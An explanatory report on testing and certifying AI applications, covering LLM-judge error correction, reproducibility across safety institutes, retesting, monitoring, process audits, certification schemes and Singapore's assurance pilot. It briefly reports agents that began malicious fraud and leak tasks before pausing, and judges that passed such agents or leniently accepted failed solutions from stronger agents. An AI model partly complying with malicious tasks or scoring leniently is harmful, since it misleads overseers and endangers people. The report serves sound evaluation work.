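Error rates estimated from a few hundred labels are themselves uncertain, and Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the interval. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate t is

√(q(1 − q)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b) ÷ (s + c − 1)

where s is the sensitivity, measured on a labelled failures, and c is the specificity, measured on b labelled acceptable replies. If the judge scores 1,000 replies and the experts label 50 failures and 200 acceptable ones, the interval around 6.7% runs from about 2% to 11%. Having the judge score a million replies instead would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

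If the experts had instead scored 250 randomly chosen chatbot replies without the judge, and found the same failure rate, their interval would be narrower, at about 4% to 10%. A judge this inaccurate therefore isn't worth using if experts must label 250 replies just to calibrate it. Judges are more useful when they make fewer errors, or when a method uses the experts' labels more efficiently. One such method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts with the failure rate experts find in a random sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's score on that sample differs from its score on the other replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this method more stable than the 1978 correction when the judge is weak.

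### How well judges match experts

The results vary widely by task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* covers AI answers to patients' questions around the time of surgery, a use close to that of the hospital chatbot. The judge and the physicians sorted the answers into four categories and agreed 93.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.852, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

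Raw agreement alone can mislead. If an application fails 5% of the time, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts on 95% of cases while catching no failures. A client should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity, or at least kappa.

Models are less reliable as judges when they assess agents. Government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise in which two models acted as agents, two others judged them, and people checked the verdicts. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

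In most languages the judges were too lenient. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. Human annotators failed these agents for partly complying, while some judges passed them because the task was unfinished. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another about borderline tasks, such as sending personal data to a doctor.

Running a judge twice does not reveal errors it makes both times. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on a repeat run 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that small changes in formatting or wording can also make judges less reliable, so a tester should check the judge on replies that look like the client's.

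### Would a second tester get the same result?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which cases the tester picked, but not for mistakes or arbitrary choices in how the tester ran the test, and these can matter more.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which also ran the joint exercise on agents, had found this in its first pilot. American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's score was 89.9%, more than five percentage points away from another institute's. The three teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The American and British teams had reported margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points, so the error caused by the software was about ten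 times the stated uncertainty.

On a reading test, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways, and its scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The network concluded that small differences in method can have a large impact.

Its exercise on agents, published in July 2025, tested that conclusion more systematically and gave it only partial support. Besides the work on fraud and leaks, the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark mattered most. They found no significant effect from rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process and write produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, reduced the success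 of one of the two models.

This is weak evidence that method hardly matters for agents. The institutes tried only two alternative prompts on two models, and their intervals were wide. They also ran into unplanned problems. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test machines in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models can do. In the work on fraud and leaks, the judges' first instructions listed only ways to fail, and the judges flagged some successful outcomes as failures until the team rewrote the instructions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) found no later joint exercise by the network, so newer agents have had no comparable study from it.

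The institutes also measured how much an agent's results vary from run to run. On one set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other model for 57%. With a single attempt per task, the results on about half of the set would have depended partly on luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. More attempts average out the agent's randomness but do not add tasks, so running 100 tasks ten times still covers only 100 cases.

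A client should get enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including the exact model version, prompts, settings, number of attempts and scoring code. The client should also get the transcripts, because the three institutes needed code and logs to find their own mistake.

### What makes a result expire

A certificate has a period of validity, but a test result can go out of date overnight, because it describes the application as it was when the tester ran it. Five kinds of change call for a retest:

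| Change | What could go wrong at the hospital | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The chatbot makes new mistakes on questions it used to answer correctly | The full set of questions, on both versions |
| Prompt | An instruction that fixes one type of reply spoils another | The full set |
| Documents | The chatbot finds an old leaflet, or the answer key is out of date | Questions on the changed topics, with a new key |
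| Tools | The chatbot can take actions that nobody tested | Tasks that use the tool, and attacks through it |
| Users | Patients ask about new things, or in another language | New cases from the new group |

The evidence for these triggers is uneven. The reading test shows that a prompt can affect results. The evidence on users comes from Seah and colleagues, who found that one model's pass rate on the fraud and leak tasks ranged from about 33% to 57% across languages. Removing a tool made little difference in their hacking exercises, but adding one is riskier because it lets the chatbot make new mistakes, such as moving the wrong appointment. A change of model version may be the easiest to miss, because the technology company may update a rented model without any action by the hospital. The hospital could ask for a fixed version, or at least for notice of updates.

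A retest is more informative when both versions answer the same questions, because differences in question difficulty then largely cancel out. Suppose the old chatbot got 23 of 500 questions wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong, having corrected 15 of the old mistakes and made 22 new ones. Only those 37 questions show a difference between the versions. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 22 about a third of the time, so the hospital has little evidence of an overall decline. It should still read the 22 new mistakes, since one of them might be dangerous.

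The judge's measured error rates can also become outdated, even if the judge doesn't change. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software problems, using three LLM judges and the results of running the code. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. The judges were more likely to accept failed solutions when they came from more capable agents. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

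For example, suppose the hospital's new chatbot still fails 6.7% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The judge now flags 8.7% of replies. Using the judge's old error rates, the tester would calculate a failure rate of 4.9% and report an improvement that had not happened.

The formula also magnifies such errors, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, on biology questions, this divisor was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mismatch by about eleven. Fiedler found a case where applying the same error rates to two models made the better one appear worse with high confidence. A tester who relies on a judge therefore needs some fresh expert labels for each major version, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

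### Monitoring the live application

Retesting after known changes will miss the changes that nobody noticed. The remedy is to sample real cases continually and have someone score them.

Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% rate of wrong answers, and each week a pharmacist scores 100 replies drawn at random from different conversations. She expects about five wrong ones, but chance alone will sometimes produce eight or nine. The hospital needs a threshold that rarely sounds a false alarm and still catches a real decline reasonably soon. If it investigates whenever she finds 11 or more, the binomial distribution gives these results:

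| True rate of wrong answers | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 1.1% | About 20 months |
| 6% | 3.8% | About six months |
| 10% | 42% | Two to three weeks |

This scheme would detect a doubling of the error rate quickly, but it would be slow to detect a small decline in performance. Lowering the threshold to 10 would raise the weekly chance of detecting a doubling to 55%, but would cause a false alarm about every eight months. The hospital could also track running totals over several weeks, which show slow declines better than any single week.

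Random samples often miss rare, serious failures. If 0.8% of replies are dangerous, the pharmacist will see none of them in about 45% of weeks. So the hospital should also read complaints and any replies that an LLM judge flags as dangerous, and investigate even one confirmed case. It has to leave these extra cases out of the weekly rate because they weren't chosen at random.

Some monitoring tools check the judge by having it rescore a fixed set of expert-labelled replies. Li points out that this can detect a change in the judge, but not that the judge has started scoring replies from a new version of the application incorrectly, because the fixed replies all came from earlier versions. The pharmacist's weekly labels avoid this problem, as long as she scores the replies before seeing the judge's verdicts.

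### Pass marks and grades

A pass-or-fail result is easy to put in a contract, but on a small test it depends partly on chance. A chatbot that is right 93% of the time has about a 29% chance of passing a 100-question test with a pass mark of 95%. If the supplier can take the test three times with fresh questions and show only the best result, that chance rises to about 64%. A stricter rule would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the pass mark. With a pass mark of 90%, the chatbot would then need 96 correct answers out of 100.

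A graded scale gives more information than a pass-or-fail result. Resaro, the firm that tested Tookitaki's money-laundering assistant in the Singapore pilot, has proposed an AI Solutions Quality Index with five levels. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes an index with separate quality indicators for each use, which testers can automate and people without technical training can read. Resaro intends it for ongoing assessment rather than a single certification. A hospital could use such a scale to see that a chatbot was strong on accuracy but weak on privacy, or that it had dropped a level since its last test, neither of which a second pass would show.

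Resaro sells testing, so an index that calls for repeated assessment would also bring it repeated work. The case studies offered in support of the index come from a report that Resaro published with Partnership on AI. The argument for retesting does not depend on those case studies, but an outsider would need to check whether buyers make better decisions with five levels than with two.

Distinguishing between more levels also requires more test cases. Suppose level 3 covers accuracy from 85% to 90%, level 4 from 90% to 95%, and level 5 anything higher. The chatbot with 95 correct answers out of 100 has an interval of 89% to 98%, which overlaps all three levels.

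## What do process audits and certificates show?

A process audit examines whether the people responsible for an AI system do the work that should follow a test. If a tester finds that the hospital chatbot gives four dangerous replies in 500, someone has to correct the leaflet, decide whether to keep the chatbot running, and order a retest when the technology company changes the model. An audit can also uncover problems that no set of test questions would reveal, such as a tool that its intended users never wanted.

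### How a process audit works

Organisations that audit their own AI systems mostly keep their procedures private. Kim and colleagues have published theirs in full, including the interview questions and the grading rules. An assurer who follows it takes these steps:

1. **Identify the people.** The assurer finds out who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers (here meaning the staff who pilot the system and fit it into existing work), end-users, and the communities it affects.
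2. **Map who was responsible for what.** A *responsibility matrix* lists the roles down the side and the stages of the system's life across the top, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system. Each cell records how involved that role was at that stage, which helps the assurer decide whom to question about what.
3. **Interview them.** The assurer asks what someone in that role ought to consider at each stage, what this person was responsible for, and which tools or procedures they used.
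4. **Collect the evidence.** This includes data, source code, models and documents.
5. **Grade the work.** A *maturity matrix* covers 41 topics, and the assurer grades each one twice, once for the process people followed and once for the outcome. The grades are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.
6. **Write the report.** The assurer gives an opinion as of a certain date, lists the people and documents consulted, rates each stage and the whole system, and recommends improvements.

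The process grades come from the interviews, and the outcome grades from the documents and other evidence. Suppose the hospital made a good plan for monitoring its chatbot, with a pharmacist scoring 100 replies a week, but she changed jobs and nobody took over. The process grade for monitoring could still be Intermediate, because the hospital had considered everything it needed to watch, but the outcome grade would be Lagging, because nobody is monitoring the chatbot. "Outcome" here means what a stage produces, such as a working arrangement for monitoring, so a good outcome grade does not necessarily mean that the chatbot's answers are accurate.

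The assurer turns the 82 grades into ratings from 1 to 4. A stage gets a 1 if the assurer lacked the access to grade any item, a 2 if any grade is Lagging, and a 3 if the lowest grade is Basic. It gets a 4 only if every grade is Intermediate or better. The whole system gets the rating of its lowest-rated stage.

Under this rule, the abandoned monitoring limits the hospital to a 2, however good the other 81 grades are. That seems right for monitoring, since good paperwork elsewhere would not protect patients. But the framework weights all topics equally, so a failure to keep records of one stage would lower the rating just as much. The rule also magnifies grading errors. If an assurer has a 1% chance of wrongly grading any item as Lagging, and the errors are independent, a sound organisation has a 56% chance of at least one such error. A buyer should therefore read the individual grades, which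 the report template includes, and not rely on the overall rating.

For each weak item, the assurer recommends steps that would raise it to the next grade, and can check on a later visit whether the organisation has taken them. Ideally the assurer would visit after every stage, though Kim and colleagues accept that cost will often prevent this.

### What the trials found

Two of the researchers tried the framework on real systems. The first system was a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees. The firm had already abandoned the tool without deploying it, and the researchers' interviews with four people who had worked on it help to explain why. Leaders had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the staff who were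 supposed to use it, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Those staff received it poorly during testing.

An accuracy test might have shown how well the tool tagged documents, but it would not have uncovered any of this. An audit at the planning stage could have, and it would have cost much less than building the tool. Kim and colleagues conclude that an early assessment may be the most valuable if an organisation can afford only one.

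The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model affected people seeking housing but had no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and staff struggled to recall decisions from earlier stages. Staff had also changed during the first project, so an auditor who arrives late may find that the people who know the answers have left.

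These findings are useful, but they are weak evidence for the framework as a whole. Kim and colleagues designed the maturity matrix partly from the interviews about the tagging tool, so applying it to the same tool was not an independent test. They also did not collect the data, performance results or documents for either system. Under their own rules, missing evidence about outcomes leads to a rating of 1, for inadequate access. The trials tested the interviews and the process half of the matrix, but not the part that would show whether the organisations' accounts matched their records. Neither trial included anyone from the affected communities, and one end-user of the housing system doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

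The researchers also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. Three came from large financial companies, two were lawyers at a large carmaker, and one directed a non-profit. Each gave an opinion after a ten-minute presentation, without having used the framework. Most thought it was complete and that experienced assurers could learn it easily. Two saw little risk of mistakes, but three warned that assurers might differ in skill or judgment, and one of those three thought the resulting errors could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system. Another expert found the framework too high-level. The researchers found the experts through their own professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations, so the sample probably leans towards people who already favour this kind of work.

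Three experts also pointed out that the framework's stages fit poorly when a company uses someone else's model. The hospital rents its model, so it may be unable to show an assurer how the technology company trained it. If the assurer treats the missing records as inadequate access, the chatbot would get a 1 for that stage and therefore a 1 overall, as would almost any application built on a rented model. The experts suggested adding a role for "integrators" and skipping or replacing some stages. The assurer could then grade how the contractor chose and tested the model, which the contractor should be able to document.

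Kim and colleagues rely on the widely accepted premise that how people design and govern a system affects how it behaves, but they do not claim that good processes cause good outcomes. They grade both processes and outcomes because each gives only partial information. To show that the framework improves AI systems, they say, researchers would need a randomised study that follows organisations over several years, carries out the recommendations, and compares the results with those of other approaches. Nobody has run such a study. The premise is plausible, since a hospital that never reads complaints about its AI system will be slower to notice dangerous replies, but it could hold even if some of the 41 topics made no difference.

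### Certifying an organisation's management of AI

A process audit of one system ends in a report with many grades. A certificate is simpler to use, because a hospital can ask every bidder for the same one. The best-known candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work.

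The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing and incident reporting. The organisation must record which controls it applies and justify leaving out the others.

Certification follows the same cycle as for other management systems, such as those for quality or information security:

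- **Stage 1 audit.** The certifier reads the organisation's documents and checks whether it is ready for a full audit.
- **Stage 2 audit.** Auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation does what its documents require. It must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, and must have an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones.
- **Surveillance.** Auditors return at least once a year and check part of the system.
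- **Renewal.** The certificate lasts three years. To keep it, the organisation has to pass another full audit before it runs out.

Suppose the hospital's contractor applies. At stage 1, the auditor reads the contractor's procedure for releasing new applications, which requires a test with a pass mark. At stage 2, she picks a few projects, including the chatbot, and asks for the test results and the name of the person who approved the release. According to the records, the pass mark was 95% and the chatbot scored 96%. She can confirm from these records that the contractor followed its procedure, without testing the chatbot herself.

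ISO/IEC 42001 sets no accuracy figure for chatbots, so the contractor chooses its own pass mark. Had it chosen 80% and documented a reason, it could still have met the requirement. The auditor might question the reason, but she could not hold the contractor to a particular figure under the standard. Whether a contractor is certified therefore does not show whether its chatbot is good. The hospital learns from the certificate that the contractor has procedures for finding and correcting problems, and that an outsider saw evidence of their use.

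The certificate also covers only the activities in its stated scope. If the contractor certified its recruitment software business, the hospital can learn very little from the certificate about the team that built the chatbot. Even within the scope, auditors look at a sample of projects and may never have looked at the chatbot. So the hospital should ask for the certificate's scope and the chatbot's own records.

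A certificate can last three years, even though a test result can go out of date overnight, because it covers the contractor's procedure for handling changes to the model. The technology company could replace the model ten times in that period without invalidating the certificate, as long as the contractor kept following a sound procedure for each change. The annual visits check only that procedure, so checking a new model requires a retest.

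The certificate is also not a substitute for legal compliance. European standards bodies wrote a separate quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, which BSI, the British national standards body, published in the UK in July 2026, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

### Certifying the system itself

Other schemes examine a particular product. BSI both publishes standards and sells assessments against them. In October 2026 it launched three AI schemes, which cover high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, links the launch to growing demand for independent testing.

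The schemes differ in how directly they examine what a system does. BSI's service catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes the language-model scheme as independent testing of an adapted model against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. Of the three schemes, this is the closest to what the hospital needs, because the hospital's contractor has adapted a general model for one job. How well it fits depends on whether BSI tests the model alone or together with the leaflets, the appointment system and the filter.

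The product-risk scheme assesses how a supplier identifies and controls the risks of an AI product, using recognised risk frameworks. It is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers a product rather than the whole organisation, but it still mainly assesses management. A supplier could know exactly how often its chatbot invents facts and have a good plan for dealing with the problem, but the chatbot could still invent facts too often.

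The biometrics scheme checks systems such as facial recognition against the requirements of the EU's AI Act. BSI has a temporary Dutch accreditation for these assessments (BSI, 2026).

Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI’s AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation* describes an earlier BSI service that examined algorithms, models and datasets to verify that they performed as their supplier claimed. The facial recognition company Corsight was the first biometrics developer to complete the evaluation. Such verification is useful, but the supplier chooses what to claim. A product claimed to be 90% accurate and another claimed to be 99% accurate can both pass, so a buyer who sees only that both passed cannot tell which is more accurate.

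The accounting profession in the United States has entered the same market. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) launched a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a company that combines standards and audits for AI agents with insurance. The partners present the certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines two existing schemes, according to the Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

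In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. In the more demanding version, Type 2, the accountant tests whether the controls worked throughout a past period, often six or twelve months. Many software companies already have a SOC 2 report because their business customers ask for one. The examination was not designed to test whether an AI agent makes things up.

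The other is AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents, which adds tests of the agent's behaviour. Fieldguide (2026), a company that makes AI agents for accounting firms, announced its certificate in May. It says the certificate covers data protection, limits on what the agent may do, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. Schellman, an outside auditor, did the work. The scheme tests agents with adversarial scenarios and requires retesting at least every quarter, which suits agents better than an annual visit.

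The accounting firm KPMG has both kinds of certificate. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the firm manages AI, while its AIUC-1 certificate covers one product, an agent-based platform called aIQ Capture. KPMG (2026) reports that the platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests on hallucination, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. CFO Dive reports that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

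This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence than 900 tests might seem to provide. If the tests had been split evenly among the four named risks, each would have had 225. With no serious failure in 225 independent tests, the true rate of serious failures could still be about 1.3%. The tests were also meant to be hard, so this figure would not be the failure rate in ordinary use. The agent may also have failed some tests, since "no critical or major vulnerabilities" does not rule out lesser ones. A client would need the number of tests and failures for each risk, and the definition of "major".

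Buyers can look up certificates more easily than they can obtain such details. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security non-profit, added AIUC-1 to its public registry so that companies can find suppliers with certified agents. A registry makes it harder for suppliers to falsely claim a certificate, but it also encourages buyers to check only whether a supplier is listed.

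### Standardising the tests

If certifiers test similar products in different ways, their certificates do not mean the same thing. A proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is meant to reduce this problem. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as a standard method for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI systems, intended to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The standard builds on IMDA's starter kit for testing and on experience from Singapore's testing sandbox.

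The three institutes' exercise with school mathematics problems shows why a standard could help. Their scores differed because of details such as how each team extracted the final answer. A standard could set these choices in advance, or at least require testers to report them. For red-teaming, it might specify how long testers try and what they record.

Standardising the method would not determine what level of performance is acceptable. Even if two laboratories followed the method exactly and agreed that the hospital chatbot gives dangerous replies 0.8% of the time, the hospital would still have to decide whether to accept that rate.

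In April 2026, ISO/IEC 42119-8 was a proposal that Singapore had put before the international committee for AI standards. A proposal normally goes through several drafts and votes before it is published, a process that often takes two or three years. Until then, certifiers who say they test "to ISO standards" must be referring to other standards.

### What each one covers

The table compares the schemes. Its fourth column combines formal validity periods with how long the evidence stays relevant, because some assessments describe only the version the assessor saw.

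| Scheme | What it covers | Evidence | How long it lasts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' audit | One AI system and the people responsible for it | Interviews, data, code, documents | An opinion as of one date | Whether good grades lead to better results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI, within a stated scope | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Three years, with visits at least yearly | How well any given application works |
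| BSI, biometrics | A high-risk biometric system | Assessment against the EU's AI Act | Up to four years under the Act; a substantial change needs a new assessment | How well a particular deployer uses it |
| BSI, language models | An adapted language model | Tests of quality, safety and fitness for purpose | Until the tested version changes | Faults in any parts outside the test |
| BSI, product risk | How a supplier manages one product's risks | Assessment against risk frameworks | Until the product or its risks change | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the buyer |
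| AICPA and AIUC | A company's controls and its AI agents | SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 tests | SOC 2 Type 2 covers a past period; AIUC-1 needs retests at least quarterly | How the agent does on the buyer's own tasks |

No single row covers everything the hospital wants to know. It could reasonably ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to shortlist contractors, then pay for a test on its own leaflets and patients' questions. If it can afford only one, the test is probably the better choice for a chatbot that advises on blood thinners, because a wrong answer could hurt someone before any procedure corrects it.

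### Is it too early to certify?

One objection to certificates is that they imply an agreement about how to assess AI that experts have not reached. A buyer who sees a certificate on an electrical plug can assume that engineers settled the test decades ago, and may wrongly assume the same about a certified AI agent.

The standards are still changing. Sensiba, a firm that audits against AIUC-1, says the standard is updated quarterly. The AICPA is also revising the criteria for SOC 2, with comments open until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The criteria for both halves of the new American certification could therefore soon differ from those at its launch. Germany's federal office for information security (also called BSI, but unrelated to the British body) published a draft framework for AI audits in July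 2026 and asked for comments, as usd's *A5* (2026) reports. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes a separate German project that had already produced a voluntary quality standard and a testing portal for lower-risk AI. These efforts may converge, but a supplier could currently satisfy one and fail another.

Kim and colleagues' framework has the same difficulty. They based its "baseline industry expectations" on earlier research and their own experience of building AI systems. A team with different experience might have set different expectations.

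They argue that a common framework has benefits that one-off audits lack, even when those audits find the same problems. If three suppliers give the hospital reports from three auditors, each with its own questions and grades, the hospital cannot easily compare them. If all three reports covered the same 41 topics, the hospital could see that one supplier monitors its product and another does not. Organisations would also know in advance what an assurer expects. One of the six experts valued the framework because it promotes a "mutual understanding of what good looks like".

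A shared method is also easier to correct. If serious incidents kept happening at organisations with good grades for monitoring, the people who maintain the matrix would have reason to change the criteria. If each assurer used its own private method, nobody could see the pattern. But this only works if assurers publish enough grades for others to compare with incidents, and most clients would rather keep their grades confidential.

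A bad common measure can mislead every buyer in the same direction, and suppliers will learn to satisfy it. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations might use assurance for show, and suggest studying whether regular publication of reports would discourage this. Frequent updates to its requirements let AIUC respond to new kinds of attack within months, but they also make certificates harder to compare, because two agents certified in different quarters may have met different requirements.

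The objection seems strongest against certificates of performance, because the choice of test method can change the result, as the three institutes found. The audit cycle behind ISO/IEC 42001 is established, but it is uncertain whether the practices it checks make AI applications better. Waiting for full agreement would leave buyers with suppliers' own claims in the meantime, which is worse. A reasonable compromise is to certify now but put the versions of the standard and the application, the scope and the evidence on every certificate, so that when the methods improve, buyers can tell what an early certificate was worth.

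Certifiers could also measure how consistent they are before anyone agrees on the ideal method. Two firms could separately assess the same application against the same standard and compare their findings. Kim and colleagues report no such comparison for their matrix, although three of their experts worried about consistency. If two competent firms often disagreed about whether the hospital's chatbot should pass, the certificate would depend too much on which firm the contractor had hired.

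## What did Singapore's trials of independent testing find?

Since February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have paired organisations that use generative AI with outside firms that test it. The programme has covered 30 applications, including a hospital's report summariser, an airport's chatbot and an agent that interviews job applicants. The published accounts describe in detail how the testers worked and what difficulties they met, but contain much less about how well the applications performed.

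### The 2025 pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot ran from February to May 2025, and most of the testing took place in March and April. It brought together 16 testing firms and 17 deployers from ten industries. About half of these organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Canada, Germany and Taiwan.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to use at least one large language model (or a model that also handles images or sound), and had to be live or about to go live. The tester had to examine the whole application and could not be the organisation that had built or deployed it. The pilot covered only technical testing, so nobody audited the deployers' procedures.

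Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served customers or the public. Twelve had a "human in the loop", a person who handles the output as part of the normal workflow, and the other five had some human involvement outside the workflow. An employee therefore had a chance to catch mistakes in most of the tools, though this is harder with the hospital chatbot, which answers patients directly.

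Five of the "deployers" were suppliers: MIND Interview, Tookitaki, Unique, ultra mAInds and Fourtitude. They intended their applications for client businesses, so they were having their own products tested and could tell buyers about it.

Inaccuracy was the most common concern, in 15 of the 17 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were each a concern in nine. Reputational damage and unfair bias were concerns in five cases each, security and improper disclosure of data in three each, and poor transparency to users in one. This order probably reflects the kinds of application in the pilot. Fifteen summarised text and 13 looked up documents before answering, and both tasks depend on getting facts right.

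Testers used simulated edge cases for ten applications, application-specific test sets for nine, and red-teaming for seven. They apparently used standard benchmarks for five (the chart's label for that bar seems to be a mistake), mainly to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. LLM judges and human reviewers were the most common scorers.

Most testers used only a few hundred cases, though two firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. In many pairs, the two partners together spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Three hundred cases without a failure are just enough to show that a failure rate is below 1%, so most of the tests could not have ruled out rarer problems.

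Specialists can also get the required number of prompts wrong. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. If failures are independent, 10,000 prompts give a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

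### The four recommendations

The Foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

"Test what matters" is a response to deployers' difficulty in deciding what a good result would be. Published lists of AI risks are long, many of the tasks had never been automated before, and free text is harder to mark than a number. Standard metrics do not remove the difficulty. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a "faithfulness" score can measure whether the source supports a statement, or only whether the source does not contradict it. If the hospital's leaflet tells patients to stop eating six hours before a procedure but never mentions coffee, a chatbot that also tells them to avoid coffee the day before would fail the first version and pass the second. Giving every fact equal weight causes a similar problem, because a colonoscopy summary could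 get most facts right and still be useless if it left out the number of polyps.

The advice not to expect ready-made test data has the best numerical support. Participants in 13 of the 17 cases had trouble finding or generating suitable data, while no other difficulty affected more than five cases. Even Changi General Hospital, which had past reports for its colonoscopy summariser, needed experts to label them afresh. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes the Changi Airport chatbot as covering check-in, transit, shops and transport. To test it, Guardrails AI worked with airport staff to invent types of traveller, then used a language model to write many questions based on them.

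Two other testers had similar experiences. AIDX tested HealthHub AI, a public health assistant, and concluded that fixed test sets were inadequate for an application whose context keeps changing, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025). Resaro later tested LawNet AI, a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. Its *Grounding Legal Research* reports that general-purpose synthetic questions were poorly suited to law, because newer judgments can supersede older ones and a small change in a question can change the right answer. An answer key written without enough context may also be wrong. Both firms sell custom testing, so they gain if buyers believe that fixed or general-purpose tests are inadequate, but the deployers reported the same difficulty.

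"Look under the hood" means testing the steps inside an application. The pilot's main example is the colonoscopy case, where SoftServe checked the extracted facts as well as the recommendation. The main report explains how such checks can help, for instance by tracing the cause of a poor score, but gives no results from them. In the other example, Advai attacked CheckMate's scam-checking service, and knowing what each step passed to the next helped it refine its attacks. Two cases are weak support for a general rule, and the Foundation says the extra work is better suited to high-stakes uses. In four cases, testers also found that the application did not keep detailed enough records of its intermediate steps.

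The remaining recommendation is to use LLM judges "with skill and caution". The AI Verify Foundation considers them unavoidable for some questions, such as whether a reply fits a company's values, because experts cannot read every output. Most testers had people check the judge's verdicts. PwC, which tested applications for two banks, warned that a judge may be biased if it shares an underlying model with the application, although it had not seen this in its own assessments. The main report gives no error rates for any judge, so the pilot does not show how well the testers' precautions worked.

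Testing needed experts at every stage, from choosing risks to interpreting results, and deployers tended to underestimate how much of the experts' time it would take. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) lists the difficulty of getting busy clinicians to keep checking small improvements. A hospital that budgets only for the tester's fee has probably left out a large part of the cost.

### The sandbox that followed

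The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes tests that last up to three months and end in a published case study or report. The programme offers neither a software environment to test in nor regulatory approval, so a company cannot present its participation as a licence. An application must add something new to what the organisers know. The results therefore do not indicate how typical applications perform.

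AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories. That total appears to include the pilot, since the Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

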